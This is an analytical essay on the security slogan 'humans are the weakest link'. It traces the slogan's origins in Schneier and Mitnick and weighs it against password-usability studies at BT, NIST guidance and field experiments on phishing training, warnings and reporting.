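# "Humans are the weakest link": the security metaphor, its critics and human oversight of AI

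## Where "humans are the weakest link" comes from and what it claims

"Humans are the weakest link" is a stock phrase in computer security. Those who use it compare an organisation's defences to a chain and claim that people are the part most likely to fail. Security professionals have repeated it for more than twenty-five years in training courses, trade articles and academic papers. Critics, many of them researchers who study how people use security software, argue that most of these human failures begin with badly designed systems. Some add that alert employees stop attacks that software misses. A similar argument is now common in AI safety, where many plans rely on a person to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong.

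### Basic terms

A chain can bear only as much load as its weakest link can, so strengthening any other link adds nothing. The metaphor applies this idea to security, on the reasoning that an attacker needs only one way in. For example, better encryption does not help a company whose staff will read out a password over the phone.

Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. In phishing, its most common form, the attacker sends a message, usually an email, that tempts the reader to click a link, open a file or type a password. In pretexting, the attacker invents a situation, such as a colleague with a broken computer, and keeps up a live exchange with the victim.

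Usable security is the study of how to design security mechanisms around what people can do and are trying to do. Its researchers consider a password rule defective if hardly anyone can follow it.

The systems view of error comes from safety science, particularly the work of the psychologist James Reason. On this view, mistakes are mostly consequences of working conditions and design, so an investigator should look beyond the person who made the last one. Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes, and argued that an accident happens when the holes line up. In his model, one person's slip does harm only if the other safeguards also fail, whereas a chain breaks when a single link fails.

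Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. The overseer may do this as a job, or may be a programmer who approves an AI agent's actions while doing other work.

### Schneier, Mitnick and the spread of the phrase

The psychologist Ciarán Mc Mahon (2020), in *In Defence of the Human Factor*, traces the phrase's use in computing to *Secrets and Lies* (2000), a book by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Mc Mahon thinks people in physical security probably used it earlier. Schneier wrote the book partly to correct a previous one, in which he had presented cryptography as a near-complete protection. He explains in the preface that years of consulting changed his mind. The mathematics held up, and the weak points were "in the hardware, the software, the networks, and the people". He had seen careless programming, a poor operating system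 and a badly chosen password undo good mathematics, and only the password was a user's doing. He then gives the sentence he had taken to repeating: "Security is a chain; it's only as secure as the weakest link." In the preface, that link could be any part of a system. A reviewer on Slashdot in September 2000 also took the book's central point to be about whole systems, and called the image "an old cliche".

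Schneier is harsher in chapter 17, *The Human Factor*. He argues that even a computer system with flawless cryptography, hardware, software and networks would not be secure, because at some point it has to deal with users, and "this interaction is the biggest security risk of them all". He writes that people "often represent the weakest link in the security chain" and blames them for repeated security failures. He used to tell clients that he could protect their data more or less perfectly, but that problems would arise where data met people. Now he tells them that "the people are abysmal", because they do not understand computers or risks, believe the information they get from computers, and just want to get their jobs done.

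The fault moves from the interaction between people and machines in one sentence to the people themselves in the next, though the word "often" still limits the charge. A year later, a paper by Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich of University College London dropped that limit. *Transforming the "Weakest Link"* (2001) quotes Schneier's book, without a page number, as stating that "people are the weakest link in the chain". The difference matters for testing the claim, because a run of breaches through faulty software would count against "are" but would be compatible with "often represent".

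*Secrets and Lies* was also friendlier to users in places. A reader's list of the book's working principles, titled *The Security Processes*, includes "Enlist the Users" alongside "Secure the Weakest Link".

Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who had spent about five years in prison, had used the phrase some months before Schneier's book came out. He testified on 2 March 2000 at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (2000). He told the senators that companies waste the millions they spend on firewalls and encryption, because none of it addresses "the weakest link in the security chain". He described how he had got confidential records from the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration. He phoned employees to learn the name of the computer system and the commands staff used. Then he phoned other employees, posed as a colleague with computer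 trouble, and had them enter the commands for him. He also talked Motorola staff into sending him the source code for a mobile phone while he walked home, which took 15 to 20 minutes. He recommended extensive training, perhaps with a videotape showing a caller manipulating someone.

In the same testimony, to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Mitnick also blamed software makers. He said that even his sophisticated techniques had depended on companies that were under pressure to ship new features and unwilling to test their products thoroughly. This point was not widely repeated, and neither was his full weakest-link sentence, which covers everyone who uses, administers, operates or accounts for the systems, including technical staff. Sasse and colleagues and an article in the business magazine CFO both quote a version that ends at the word "chain". Without the list, readers will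 easily suppose that he meant only ordinary users.

Two years later Mitnick and William Simon published *The Art of Deception*, whose first chapter is titled *Security's Weakest Link*. The chapter opens with a homeowner who fits a pick-proof lock and feels safe, although an intruder could break a window or crack the code of the garage door. Mitnick concludes that "the human factor is truly security's weakest link". The example is an odd choice to support that conclusion, because the window and the garage door are physical weaknesses and the only human failing is the owner's misplaced confidence in the lock.

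*Reconceptualizing the Human in the Loop* (Soliman and Järveläinen, 2024) examines the metaphors that security researchers take for granted. It traces the weakest link to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century school of "scientific management" in which managers set the one correct way to do a job and workers carried it out. This claim is about the origin of the metaphor's underlying idea of the worker and doesn't depend on who first used the phrase. Someone who thinks of work in Taylor's way will tend to see an employee's departure from procedure as a fault in the employee.

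The phrase is still in daily use, but some security professionals have become less comfortable with it. In IT Brew's *Why some cybersecurity professionals are sick of hearing that humans are the weakest link* (2025), Randolph Barr, a chief information security officer, says he used it in his own awareness campaigns in the early 2000s and now thinks it may be time to stop. James Cassata, a security architect also interviewed for the article, sees some truth in the phrase but would prefer to call humans "your greatest asset".

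### Three readings of the claim

People who repeat the phrase may mean any of three things. The descriptive claim is that people are involved in many breaches. The comparative claim is that people are weaker than the other parts of the system. The prescriptive claim is that an organisation should therefore train its people, restrict them or remove them from the process.

The usual evidence for the descriptive reading is the American telecoms company Verizon's annual figure for the share of breaches that involve the "human element". In its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, the share is 62%. It was 60% the year before, and Verizon's analysts consider the rise too small, given their error margins, to deserve much discussion.

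This wide category includes any breach that needed an unwitting person to progress, but excludes deliberate wrongdoing by insiders. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) counts breaches in which a human was a "gating factor", as opposed to fully automated attacks. Someone had to pick up the telephone, click on an email, visit a website or take part in some other way. The chart of components, which DomainTools reproduces, gives 32% for the abuse of credentials such as stolen passwords, 23% for social engineering, 14% for errors and 7% for people opening or downloading malicious software. These add up to more than 60% because one breach can fall under several headings. Credential abuse, the largest component, reveals the least about anyone's conduct because investigators sometimes cannot find out how the attacker got the password.

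The figure also depends on how Verizon sorts its cases. The 2024 edition put the human element at 68%, as the SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) reported at the time. A year later Verizon moved some ransomware cases out of the category and restated the number as 61%, a correction several times larger than the latest annual change. Verizon's analysts add in a footnote that all breaches involve humans to some degree, because people write the vulnerable software, but the 62% does not count the programmers who left the flaws. The descriptive reading is therefore true under a definition based on whether a person took part, regardless of whether that person did anything unreasonable.

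The human-element figure can't support the comparative reading, because a breach that needs both a careless click and an unpatched program counts as human without showing which was weaker. Mc Mahon challenges this reading by pointing to the other links. Apple issued about 20 security updates for its recent mobile operating systems during 2019. He compares this with telling car owners that they must repair their cars practically every fortnight to drive safely, and asks whether anyone would then blame the drivers for accidents. Only 10.4% of devices using Google's Android system were running the latest version in May 2019. He asks why the human link should be singled out "when the other links need constant repair."

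Mc Mahon argues that users get blamed because they make an "acceptable" accident cause, an idea he borrows from the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti. An acceptable cause is one that an organisation can correct at tolerable cost and that fits what everyone already regards as an explanation. Dismissing an employee meets both conditions, while repairing the patchy state of networked computing meets neither. Mc Mahon gives the example of an office worker whose job requires clicking on perhaps hundreds of links a day. When one of them is malicious, the same act that was correct the day before becomes the cause of the infection. He adds that better filtering has left such workers with less practice at spotting phishing emails, because they now see fewer of them.

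More recent numbers support his view of the technical links. Verizon reports that software flaws are now the most common way into an organisation and were the starting point for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38%, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

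But flaws in the technical link do not make the human one strong. Mc Mahon's count of updates measures how often Apple repaired its software, and a frequently repaired link may be in better condition than a neglected one. Verizon's breakdown of first steps is also compatible with the metaphor, since stolen credentials (13%), phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%) together account for slightly more than software flaws. Mitnick told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that deception by telephone worked so well that he "rarely had to go towards a technical attack". He was comparing the two routes directly, but he was an unusually gifted liar describing the systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Which link is weakest depends on the attacker, the target and the year. Mc Mahon shows that nobody may assume it is people, without establishing that it is something else.

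Even if the comparative reading were true, the prescriptive one would not follow. If people fail at a task, an employer can train them or change the task. People who call humans the weakest link also disagree on the remedy. Mitnick wanted user education. The reviewer in Security Boulevard's *Book Review* (2014) takes the weakness of people to be a main lesson of *Secrets and Lies*, but worries as much about a shortage of qualified staff to run the security tools, which is a reason to hire more people. Sasse and colleagues accept that users' behaviour plays a part in many security failures, but conclude from their own studies of passwords that designers should look for the causes of that behaviour. They think the label repeats a "human error" mindset that had held back the design of safety-critical systems until the late 1980s.

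Mc Mahon also thinks that treating employees as a weakness can make them one. He cites research by Posey and colleagues in which employees who felt their organisation did not trust them misused computers more after it introduced new security measures. He also helped run a survey of 118 senior European security professionals, in which only 29% agreed that their organisations disciplined users' errors fairly and transparently, regardless of seniority. The survey records professionals' opinions of their own workplaces and cannot show that unfairness caused any breach.

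### Schneier's later view

By March 2013 Schneier was calling security awareness training "a waste of time", in the words of a Slashdot headline. He made the argument more fully in a magazine column, *Stop Trying to Fix the User* (Schneier, 2016). He begins with a favourite experiment of security researchers, who scatter USB sticks around an organisation's grounds and count how many people plug them in. He writes that such studies are great for making professionals feel superior, but that "the problem isn't the users". He blames designers who have built security so badly that it requires people to act against common sense.

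Schneier gives three examples. Browser warnings fail, however researchers word or colour them, because users have learned that they are almost always meaningless and see only an obstacle between them and a web page. Passwords make no sense for a site that someone visits once or twice a year. Users know this and click "I forgot my password" each time, so the site is only as secure as their email account. The industry spent two decades teaching people that links are there to be clicked, and cannot now train them to avoid phishing links. He wants security that works "given (or despite) what people do". He welcomes automatic updates, opening documents in Google Docs to isolate them from the user's machine, and running programs in a sandbox, where they cannot damage the rest of the computer.

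Between 2000 and 2016, Schneier changed his mind less about how users behave than about whether they are to blame. In *The Human Factor* he had already observed that people just want to get their jobs done, and in 2016 he uses the same observation to explain why they click through warnings. He still expects users to click on bad links and choose poor passwords, but he no longer thinks these habits make people "abysmal" or hopes to correct them. He presents the column as something he had been arguing for years, and credits Angela Sasse, the first author of the 2001 paper, with having argued it for longer. The column is a short polemic. Schneier mentions having read dozens of studies on warnings but gives no figures from any of them, and "nothing works" is a sweeping verdict on that research. Sasse and her colleagues had been collecting figures on passwords since the late 1990s.

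## What studies of passwords at work found

The first study began because a technology company was worried about the cost of resetting passwords. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, investigated why employees break password rules, which security staff tended to blame on carelessness. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from that company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm.

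Employees blamed the rules for how they handled passwords. One said he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Others kept the same password and changed only the number at the end, as in name1, name2, name3. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote passwords down, according to the article, but a footnote shows that the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

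The interviews also showed that staff often knew little about password security. Both firms had let them choose their own passwords without explaining what makes one hard to crack. One man thought his wife's maiden name was safe because a stranger was unlikely to guess it, although names are among the first things a cracking program tries. Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which security departments tell users as little as possible, so users underestimate the threat, see no point in the rules and get round them. The departments then conclude that users are "inherently insecure" and bring in stricter rules, which take more effort to follow. Staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, looked after their own passwords very well.

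### Four studies, mostly at BT

*Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, the 2001 paper that objected to Schneier's phrase because it blames users, took the argument further with data from the British telecoms company BT. Sasse and colleagues looked for the causes of insecure behaviour in the technology, the task and the workplace, and drew on four sets of data:

- questionnaires from 144 BT employees about the last problem that had forced them to get a password reset
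- six months of logs from BT's password helpdesk
- interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 17 people, of whom ten worked at BT, six were doctoral students and one was a systems administrator in finance
- login records of 32 students who used a website to practise and submit coursework.

Employees at BT's research park had 16 passwords each on average, with individual totals from 3 to 52, according to Brostoff's doctoral thesis, *Improving password system effectiveness* (2005). A second group in the BT data, people who had just needed a new voicemail PIN, averaged 11.

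The interviews and student records showed that users who failed to log in had usually remembered part of the password, or had typed an old one or one for another machine. In Brostoff's analysis of the student records, 37% of the errors were expired passwords and another 15% were other password-like strings. But plain forgetting was more prominent in the BT questionnaires, where it accounted for 59% of the problems he could classify. The difference may be partly in wording, since people who half remember a password will probably tell the helpdesk that they forgot it. About 30% of the classifiable problems had nothing to do with memory. For example, some passwords had expired while their owners were away, and some employees had inherited a machine without its password.

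Forced password changes also caused problems. Sasse and colleagues report that 13% of all password problems came just after someone had changed a PIN. Brostoff calculated that if problems were spread evenly across the month, about 5% of those affecting people with monthly changes would fall on the day of the change. He found 14%, though the comparison is rough because "just after" can mean more than one day. The student records are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. On average, failed logins came four days after a password change and successful ones ten days after.

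### Why people break the rules

Memory is part of the explanation. People remember meaningful things better than meaningless ones, and a strong password is usually meaningless. Memories fade without use, and similar memories interfere with each other. People also can't forget on demand, so last month's password makes this month's harder to recall. Yet logging in requires remembering every character exactly.

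BT's voicemail system shows how much rules can add to the difficulty of remembering a PIN. Its PINs had six digits and expired every month, and users could not reuse any of their last twelve. Brostoff looked at people who had needed a reset for a password or PIN they used at least 30 times a month. Of those with a voicemail PIN, 57% had forgotten it, compared with 20% of those with an ordinary password.

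Logging in is also what Sasse and colleagues call an enabling task, one that people must complete before they can start their work. The delay is easier to notice than the benefit. If a password reset takes 15 minutes and an important customer wants a quote now, the employee borrows a colleague's password. Team members who share files but have individual passwords will swap passwords for the same reason.

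Password rules often conflict with the job. Sasse and colleagues give the example of an aircraft designer who uses six systems. Company policy requires a different strong password for each, changed every month. She therefore has to learn 72 new passwords a year, and after each change she can confuse the six old ones with the new. One Sunday she cannot remember the password for some files and can't reach anyone for help. She misses a deadline and her boss reprimands her. From then on she keeps her passwords on a note under her mouse mat, where an industrial spy working as a cleaner finds them. The company had set her a memory task she could not do and then punished her for the missed deadline, but an investigator who considered only the note would record a careless user.

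Caution can also hurt a person's standing with colleagues. Interviewees described people who followed the rules, sometimes including themselves, as "paranoid" or "pedantic". Sharing a password was a sign of trust, so refusing to share one, or locking the screen before leaving the desk, could seem insulting. Other explanations reflect less well on users. Many thought that nobody would target them, or that an intruder could do little damage. They knew they were breaking the rules but did not expect to be held accountable, because everyone else was doing the same. Seventeen interviews can show that these reasons exist, but not how common they are.

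### What the reset figures show

BT's security staff blamed the rising number of password resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", whom they defined as people needing six or more a month. According to Brostoff, BT reported these people to their line managers, who could start disciplinary proceedings. In the helpdesk logs, however, 91.7% of resets were for other users. Sasse and colleagues conclude that "more than 90% of users cannot cope" with passwords in the way their employer expected.

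This does not follow, because a group's share of resets does not show what share of users needed one. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and its helpdesk carries out 100 resets a month, 91.7% of them for ordinary users. Even if those 92 or so resets were all for different people, only about 9% of the staff would have needed one that month. A single repeat offender could account for the other eight, and some 900 employees would have needed none.

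According to Brostoff's thesis, about 120,000 employees were registered with the helpdesk, and some 47,000 of them, or 39.5%, needed at least one reset during the six months. He puts the full-year figure at 90,000 people, or 75%. That is nearly double the six-month count, so it could be right only if very few people called in both halves of the year. This is unlikely because more than half of the callers needed at least two resets within the six months. The full-year share is probably well above 40% but below 75%.

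The corrected figure still counts against BT's theory. Only about 150 people met BT's definition of a repeat offender, and they accounted for 8.3% of the resets. About 30% of those resets were for accounts that departments passed from one temporary worker to the next, and the official procedure required a reset at each handover.

A looser version of the theory, that a minority of staff created much of the work, is better supported. Brostoff's table implies that about 6,700 people, under 6% of registered staff, accounted for 45% of resets. He rejects this version too, because people with four resets or fewer in six months accounted for the rest, slightly over half. The logs cannot show whether the 6,700 were careless or had more passwords and stricter systems than their colleagues.

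All the employee figures come from one large company, BT, and Brostoff could not draw a representative sample of its employees. He infers that only about 12% of the people who received the voicemail questionnaire returned it. He also could not run an experiment, because BT's security departments would not have relaxed the password rules for him and he thought it unethical to tighten them. His evidence for the effect of the rules is therefore mostly correlational.

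The four studies are good evidence that password systems asked too much of ordinary employees, which undermines the inference from "people fail" to "people are at fault". None of them counted break-ins or tested whether people are weaker than the other parts of the system.

### Remedies, and a case for punishment

Sasse and colleagues would begin by reducing the number of passwords. Single sign-on, which lets one login open every system, would cut the aircraft designer's 72 new passwords a year to 12. Keeping separate logins but ending the monthly changes would cut them to six. Where a company can't afford single sign-on, they suggest letting people use the same password on several systems. They also want people to see instructions for making a good password when they have to choose one. For rarely used systems, they suggest login methods that rely on recognition or accept a partly correct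 answer.

They reject Schneier's suggestion that people write their passwords down, because a written password is harder to protect than a memorised one. Brostoff had changed his mind by the time of his thesis. About 45% of his respondents admitted to writing passwords down, and he concluded that employers should help them do it safely. He also proposed locking an account after ten failed attempts instead of three, because many students who failed several times eventually logged in without help.

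The 2001 paper still holds users partly responsible. Under the heading "Appropriately punish behaviour, not its consequences", Sasse and colleagues advise employers to warn staff that a break-in through their account will lead to detailed questions about their past conduct. The employer should then punish any insecure behaviour it finds, whether or not it led to the break-in, and tell other staff about it. This is fairer than punishing only the person whose mistake led to a break-in, but luck still plays a part because the questions begin only after a break-in. Sasse and colleagues also say that nobody can enforce unworkable rules, so the employer has to fix the rules first.

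They called this approach a "fear appeal", but Sasse, the first author, later stopped believing that frightening people works. In *Scaring and Bullying People into Security Won't Work* (2015), she argues that frequent false alarms teach users to ignore security warnings. She asks for more accurate detection and better tools instead of attempts to "scare, trick, and bully" people into compliance.

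### Forced password changes since 2001

Sasse and colleagues suspected that frequent changes led to weaker passwords, but noted that nobody had studied this systematically. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested instead whether a forced change shuts out an attacker who already has the old password. They used password histories from more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, and wrote a program that tried small alterations to an old password, such as a capital letter or a different digit. With unlimited guesses, the program found the new password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. In 17% of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses at a live login. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they could not tell whether the policy had made passwords weaker.

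Later survey evidence suggests that forced password changes may not lead people to choose weaker passwords. Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2018), in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, analysed answers from 356 people at many American workplaces. Those who had to change their passwords did not report choosing simpler ones or reusing more passwords from other accounts. Many altered the old password slightly, for instance by adding digits, which leaves the new one about as strong as the old and easy to work out from it. These findings rest on self-reports, but they count against the 2001 suspicion. They also suggest that the policy has little benefit.

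The policy also takes up time. Habib and colleagues cite a survey of 4,573 US Department of Commerce employees by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for the American government. NIST researchers estimated that changing passwords every 90 days took each employee 12.4 hours a year, and changing them every 60 days took 18.6 hours.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid organisations from requiring periodic password changes, but organisations must force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The guidelines also forbid rules that demand a mixture of character types, and require organisations to allow password managers and offer guidance when a person chooses a password.

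Practice has been slower to change. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025) found that some leading websites still expire passwords automatically, and some reveal their requirements only after rejecting a user's choice. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) found that 27% of the institutions studied still required everyone to change passwords regularly. One had a help page explaining why it was introducing password changes even though they were no longer considered best practice.

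## Phishing experiments and the case for people as a defence

In *Moving from a "Human-as-Problem" to a "Human-as-Solution" Cybersecurity Mindset*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2019) argue that well-intentioned people can detect and stop attacks, and that security should support them in doing so. This position, which they call "human-as-solution", goes further than accepting that password rules asked too much of employees, since someone could accept that and still want to keep people away from anything important.

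### The human as problem and as solution

Zimmermann and Renaud first asked what governments and companies see as the security problem. They read the national cybersecurity strategies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They also read reports by five security vendors (Check Point, Cisco, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec) and statements by hackers. They listed 18 problems from these documents and concluded that the documents treat the individual as the main security risk.

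Researchers found that the usual security remedies follow a pattern they call "Exclude, Train, Constrain & Control". Organisations automate people out of processes where possible, train those who remain, and write policies to restrict what they do. After a breach, investigators look for a single root cause, often one employee, and the organisation orders more training and stricter policies.

The evidence for this reading has gaps. Zimmermann and Renaud read only the forewords and executive summaries of the government strategies. Their tables list software vulnerabilities in nine of the eleven sources and a lack of awareness and skills in ten. They class software flaws as a human problem too, because developers presumably caused or overlooked them. By that reasoning almost any security problem is human, so the tables can't show that governments and vendors single out people. The remedies that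 the sources recommend are better evidence. For example, Verizon's 2018 report, which they quote, advised readers to "Automate anything you can" to reduce human error.

Zimmermann and Renaud's main example is the 2014 attack on Sony. The company suspected that someone had stolen an administrator's password, perhaps with a phishing email, and the next day the FBI lectured employees on passwords and phishing. According to Zimmermann and Renaud, the attackers had come in through Sony's website by SQL injection (entering database commands into a form meant for ordinary text) and then found everyone's passwords stored unencrypted. This account of the break-in is doubtful, because when the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer over the attack in 2018, it alleged that the attackers had got in by sending malware to Sony employees. If so, the advice on phishing was relevant. But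 Sony had also left machines without updates and stored passwords unencrypted, and lecturing employees would not have fixed either problem.

The alternative comes from safety science. In the 1930s its researchers attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by individuals, and recommended strict rules, awareness posters and the replacement of unreliable workers. Later researchers studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have very few accidents for such complex operations. Staff there were free to react to changing conditions and could report errors without fear of punishment. Zimmermann and Renaud adapt these findings into six principles for security:

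- acknowledge that people can be part of the solution
- balance resistance to attacks with resilience, the ability to cope with them and recover
- encourage communication among people and collaboration between people and machines
- defer to expertise, including employees' knowledge of their own jobs
- learn from incidents without blaming individuals
- study what goes right as well as what goes wrong.

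*Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* (2024), an article in Communications of the ACM, compares this position with two older ones. Constraining approaches limit what people can do, which against phishing could mean a filter that blocks suspicious emails. Considering approaches fit security to people's abilities, as Sasse and colleagues wanted for passwords. For phishing, an example would be a visible warning on external emails. Enabling approaches support what people can contribute, so an organisation could find out why some employees noticed and reported an attack, and then help others do the same.

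Employers can combine all three, but according to the article the three sometimes clash, for instance when staff offer ideas and the company rejects them for breaking current policy. The article also acknowledges that research on enabling approaches is scarce. Of the 49 studies of security behaviour in a review it cites, 36 concentrated on whether people complied with rules and only 10 also looked at voluntary contributions.

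In August 2026 Julie Haney and Jody Jacobs took up the idea of people as a defence in a NIST post, *Stronger Cybersecurity Programs Start with People*. They write that people are also "defenders, reporters, and problem-solvers", and that awareness training alone "isn't cutting it" because it leaves hard-to-use security processes unchanged. The post announced plans for practical guidelines and invited comments until 30 September. It shows that the position has official support but adds no new evidence.

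### What training achieved

Many employers run phishing simulations, in which they send their own staff fake malicious emails and record who clicks. Those who click usually land on a page that explains the mistake and how to spot the next attempt, a method researchers call embedded training.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023, using ten different lures. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled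 them.

The training helped a little. Averaged over the ten lures, about 14% of the control group and about 12% of the training groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of lure mattered far more. A message about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An employer without a control group could send a lure that is hard to spot in spring and an easier one in autumn, and wrongly conclude from the drop in clicks that its training had worked.

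Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between clicking and how recently an employee had completed the annual security course. Every employee had to take the course, so the researchers could not compare them with people who had never taken it.

The effect is probably small partly because few people read the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Embedded training also reaches only the employees who click, a median of 10% in any one simulation, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months.

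Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may simply be because people who choose to finish a lesson are more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, since finishing a static page brought no such benefit, but they leave the question open.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found that training could even backfire. They worked with a large logistics, finance, transport and IT services company, which sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, and the other half clicked 3,087 times.

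A false sense of security may explain the extra clicks. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire. Reading the page was also voluntary, so the result does not cover compulsory training.

Warnings did much better in the same experiment. Lain and colleagues had the company show a third of the participants a short warning above each simulated email and another third a detailed one. The group with no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. The effect may be smaller in everyday use, because the company put warnings only on its simulated emails. A real system would also put them on some harmless messages, and people might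 learn to ignore them, as they do with browser warnings.

Embedded training did slight good in one experiment and slight harm in the other, and both results count against relying on it. An employer might reply that the main problem is a few people who click repeatedly, much as BT blamed "repeat offenders" for its password resets. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 17 simulations that a university sent to 19,341 staff. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not.

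Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between employees. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Pages that combined an emotional appeal or a rule of thumb with encouragement to report suspicious mail almost eliminated this effect. The lasting differences include the demands of the job, so they need not be matters of character. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, for example, employees who worked mainly with one specialised program, such as shop staff, were the most likely to click.

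### What reporting achieved

Click rates measure only the harm people do. Proponents of the human-as-solution position also expect people to raise the alarm. Ho and colleagues did not study this, but Lain and colleagues did, using a button for reporting suspicious messages that their partner company had added to its email program. The company gave the button to the participants and another 6,300 employees.

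About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The reporting rate stayed steady for all 15 months. Employees who received confirmation that they had caught a malicious email reported more than those who didn't, partly because Lain and colleagues counted people who had only ever reported harmless mail in the group without confirmation.

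Employees also used the button to report real attacks. In the last five months of the study, their reports led Lain and colleagues to 252 phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails, that had got past the company's filter. The researchers found the rest of each campaign by searching for messages similar to the reported ones, so the total shows how many emails the company could have caught by acting on the reports at once, not necessarily how many it stopped.

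Only 4,260 of the 14,733 participants, or 29%, reported anything. Office workers who used computers every day reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while those who worked mainly with one specialised program reported 7.6%. A company can still benefit, because it needs only one report to learn of an attack.

### One email to 100 people

Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 100 employees, each with a 10% chance of clicking and an 8% chance of reporting it. The 10% matches the median failure rate at UC San Diego Health, and the 8% is the low end of Lain and colleagues' estimate that 100 targeted employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports.

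If the employees act independently, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The chance that nobody reports the email is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. At least one click and at least one report are therefore each more than 99.9% likely. At the lower reporting rate of 5.6% that Hydari and colleagues observed, the chance of at least one report is still 99.7%.

Even if better training cut each person's chance of clicking by the 1.7 percentage points that Ho and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one click would still be 99.98%. The outcome depends instead on how soon the company can act on a report and what the attacker can do with a click before then, both of which depend on design.

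Lain and colleagues' timings imply about a 55% chance of a report within 5 minutes and a more than 90% chance within half an hour. Their claim that a report will come within 5 minutes "with high probability" holds only towards the upper end of their range. If people click about as quickly as they report, the first click is slightly more likely than not to come before the first report. A company can't count on a report to prevent the first click, but a prompt report gives it time to remove the email from other inboxes.

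Many phishing links lead to a fake login page. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct site will not fill one in there, and a hardware login key can stop an attacker who has only the stolen password from logging in. Ho and colleagues suggest that such measures may be a better use of money than training. The measures also come close to what Schneier asked for in 2016, which was security that works whatever people do.

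The assumption of independence is a simplification, because a convincing email makes everyone more likely to click and probably less likely to report it, and colleagues may warn one another. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, each simulated email went to the same number of people, but the most reported one drew 2,538 reports and the least reported drew 832.

### Objections and the authors' answers

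Zimmermann and Renaud illustrate their principles with EasyProject, an invented company that runs an online project-management service, rather than testing them in a real organisation. They describe how two versions of the company would handle the same threats. One version records which employees fail its phishing simulations and sends them for retraining. The other gives staff a reporting button, highlights the parts of a web address they should check, and does not report anyone who fails.

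In the second version of EasyProject, 78% of people never click on a phishing email all year. This figure comes from Verizon's 2018 report on real organisations, so it is not evidence that the principles work. It also looks optimistic compared with the two experiments, in which 44% of the hospital staff and 68% of Lain and colleagues' participants never clicked. Zimmermann and Renaud call their principles preliminary and ask other researchers to develop and test specific measures. Lain and colleagues tested one such measure, a reporting button, but others, such as confidential interviews about normal work after an incident, still need testing.

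Critics can also object that safety science mostly studies accidents, whereas security has to deal with attackers who look for weaknesses and change tactics when an attack fails. *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* accepts this difference but argues that the measures that help people prevent, detect and cope with threats are similar in both fields.

That answer is plausible for detection, but it gives too little weight to the attacker's choices. An attacker can use the vacation email instead of the Outlook one and send it to fewer people. With 10 targets and the same rates as before, there is a 65% chance that someone clicks and a 43% chance that nobody reports the email. Lain and colleagues' simulations imitated broad campaigns, so their results are less reassuring about messages written for one person or a small team.

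Zimmermann and Renaud admit that giving staff more freedom could help malicious insiders. They reply that most people mean well, that treating everyone as a suspect leads to resentment and workarounds, and that alert colleagues may notice an insider sooner. They would also keep existing defences. They offer no data on whether the benefits outweigh the added risk, and the 2024 article still lists malicious behaviour among its open questions.

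A further objection is that the reporting button worked because an automated filter supported it. Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of reports at 68%, but this includes reports of the company's own simulated emails. Of the 7,191 reports about other mail, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, so about 18% concerned anything more dangerous. The filter sorted these reports and left the IT department to decide 689 cases, about 1.5 a day. Without it, staff would have had to check about 16 a day. A company with 21,000 people using the button could probably handle that many, but more slowly.

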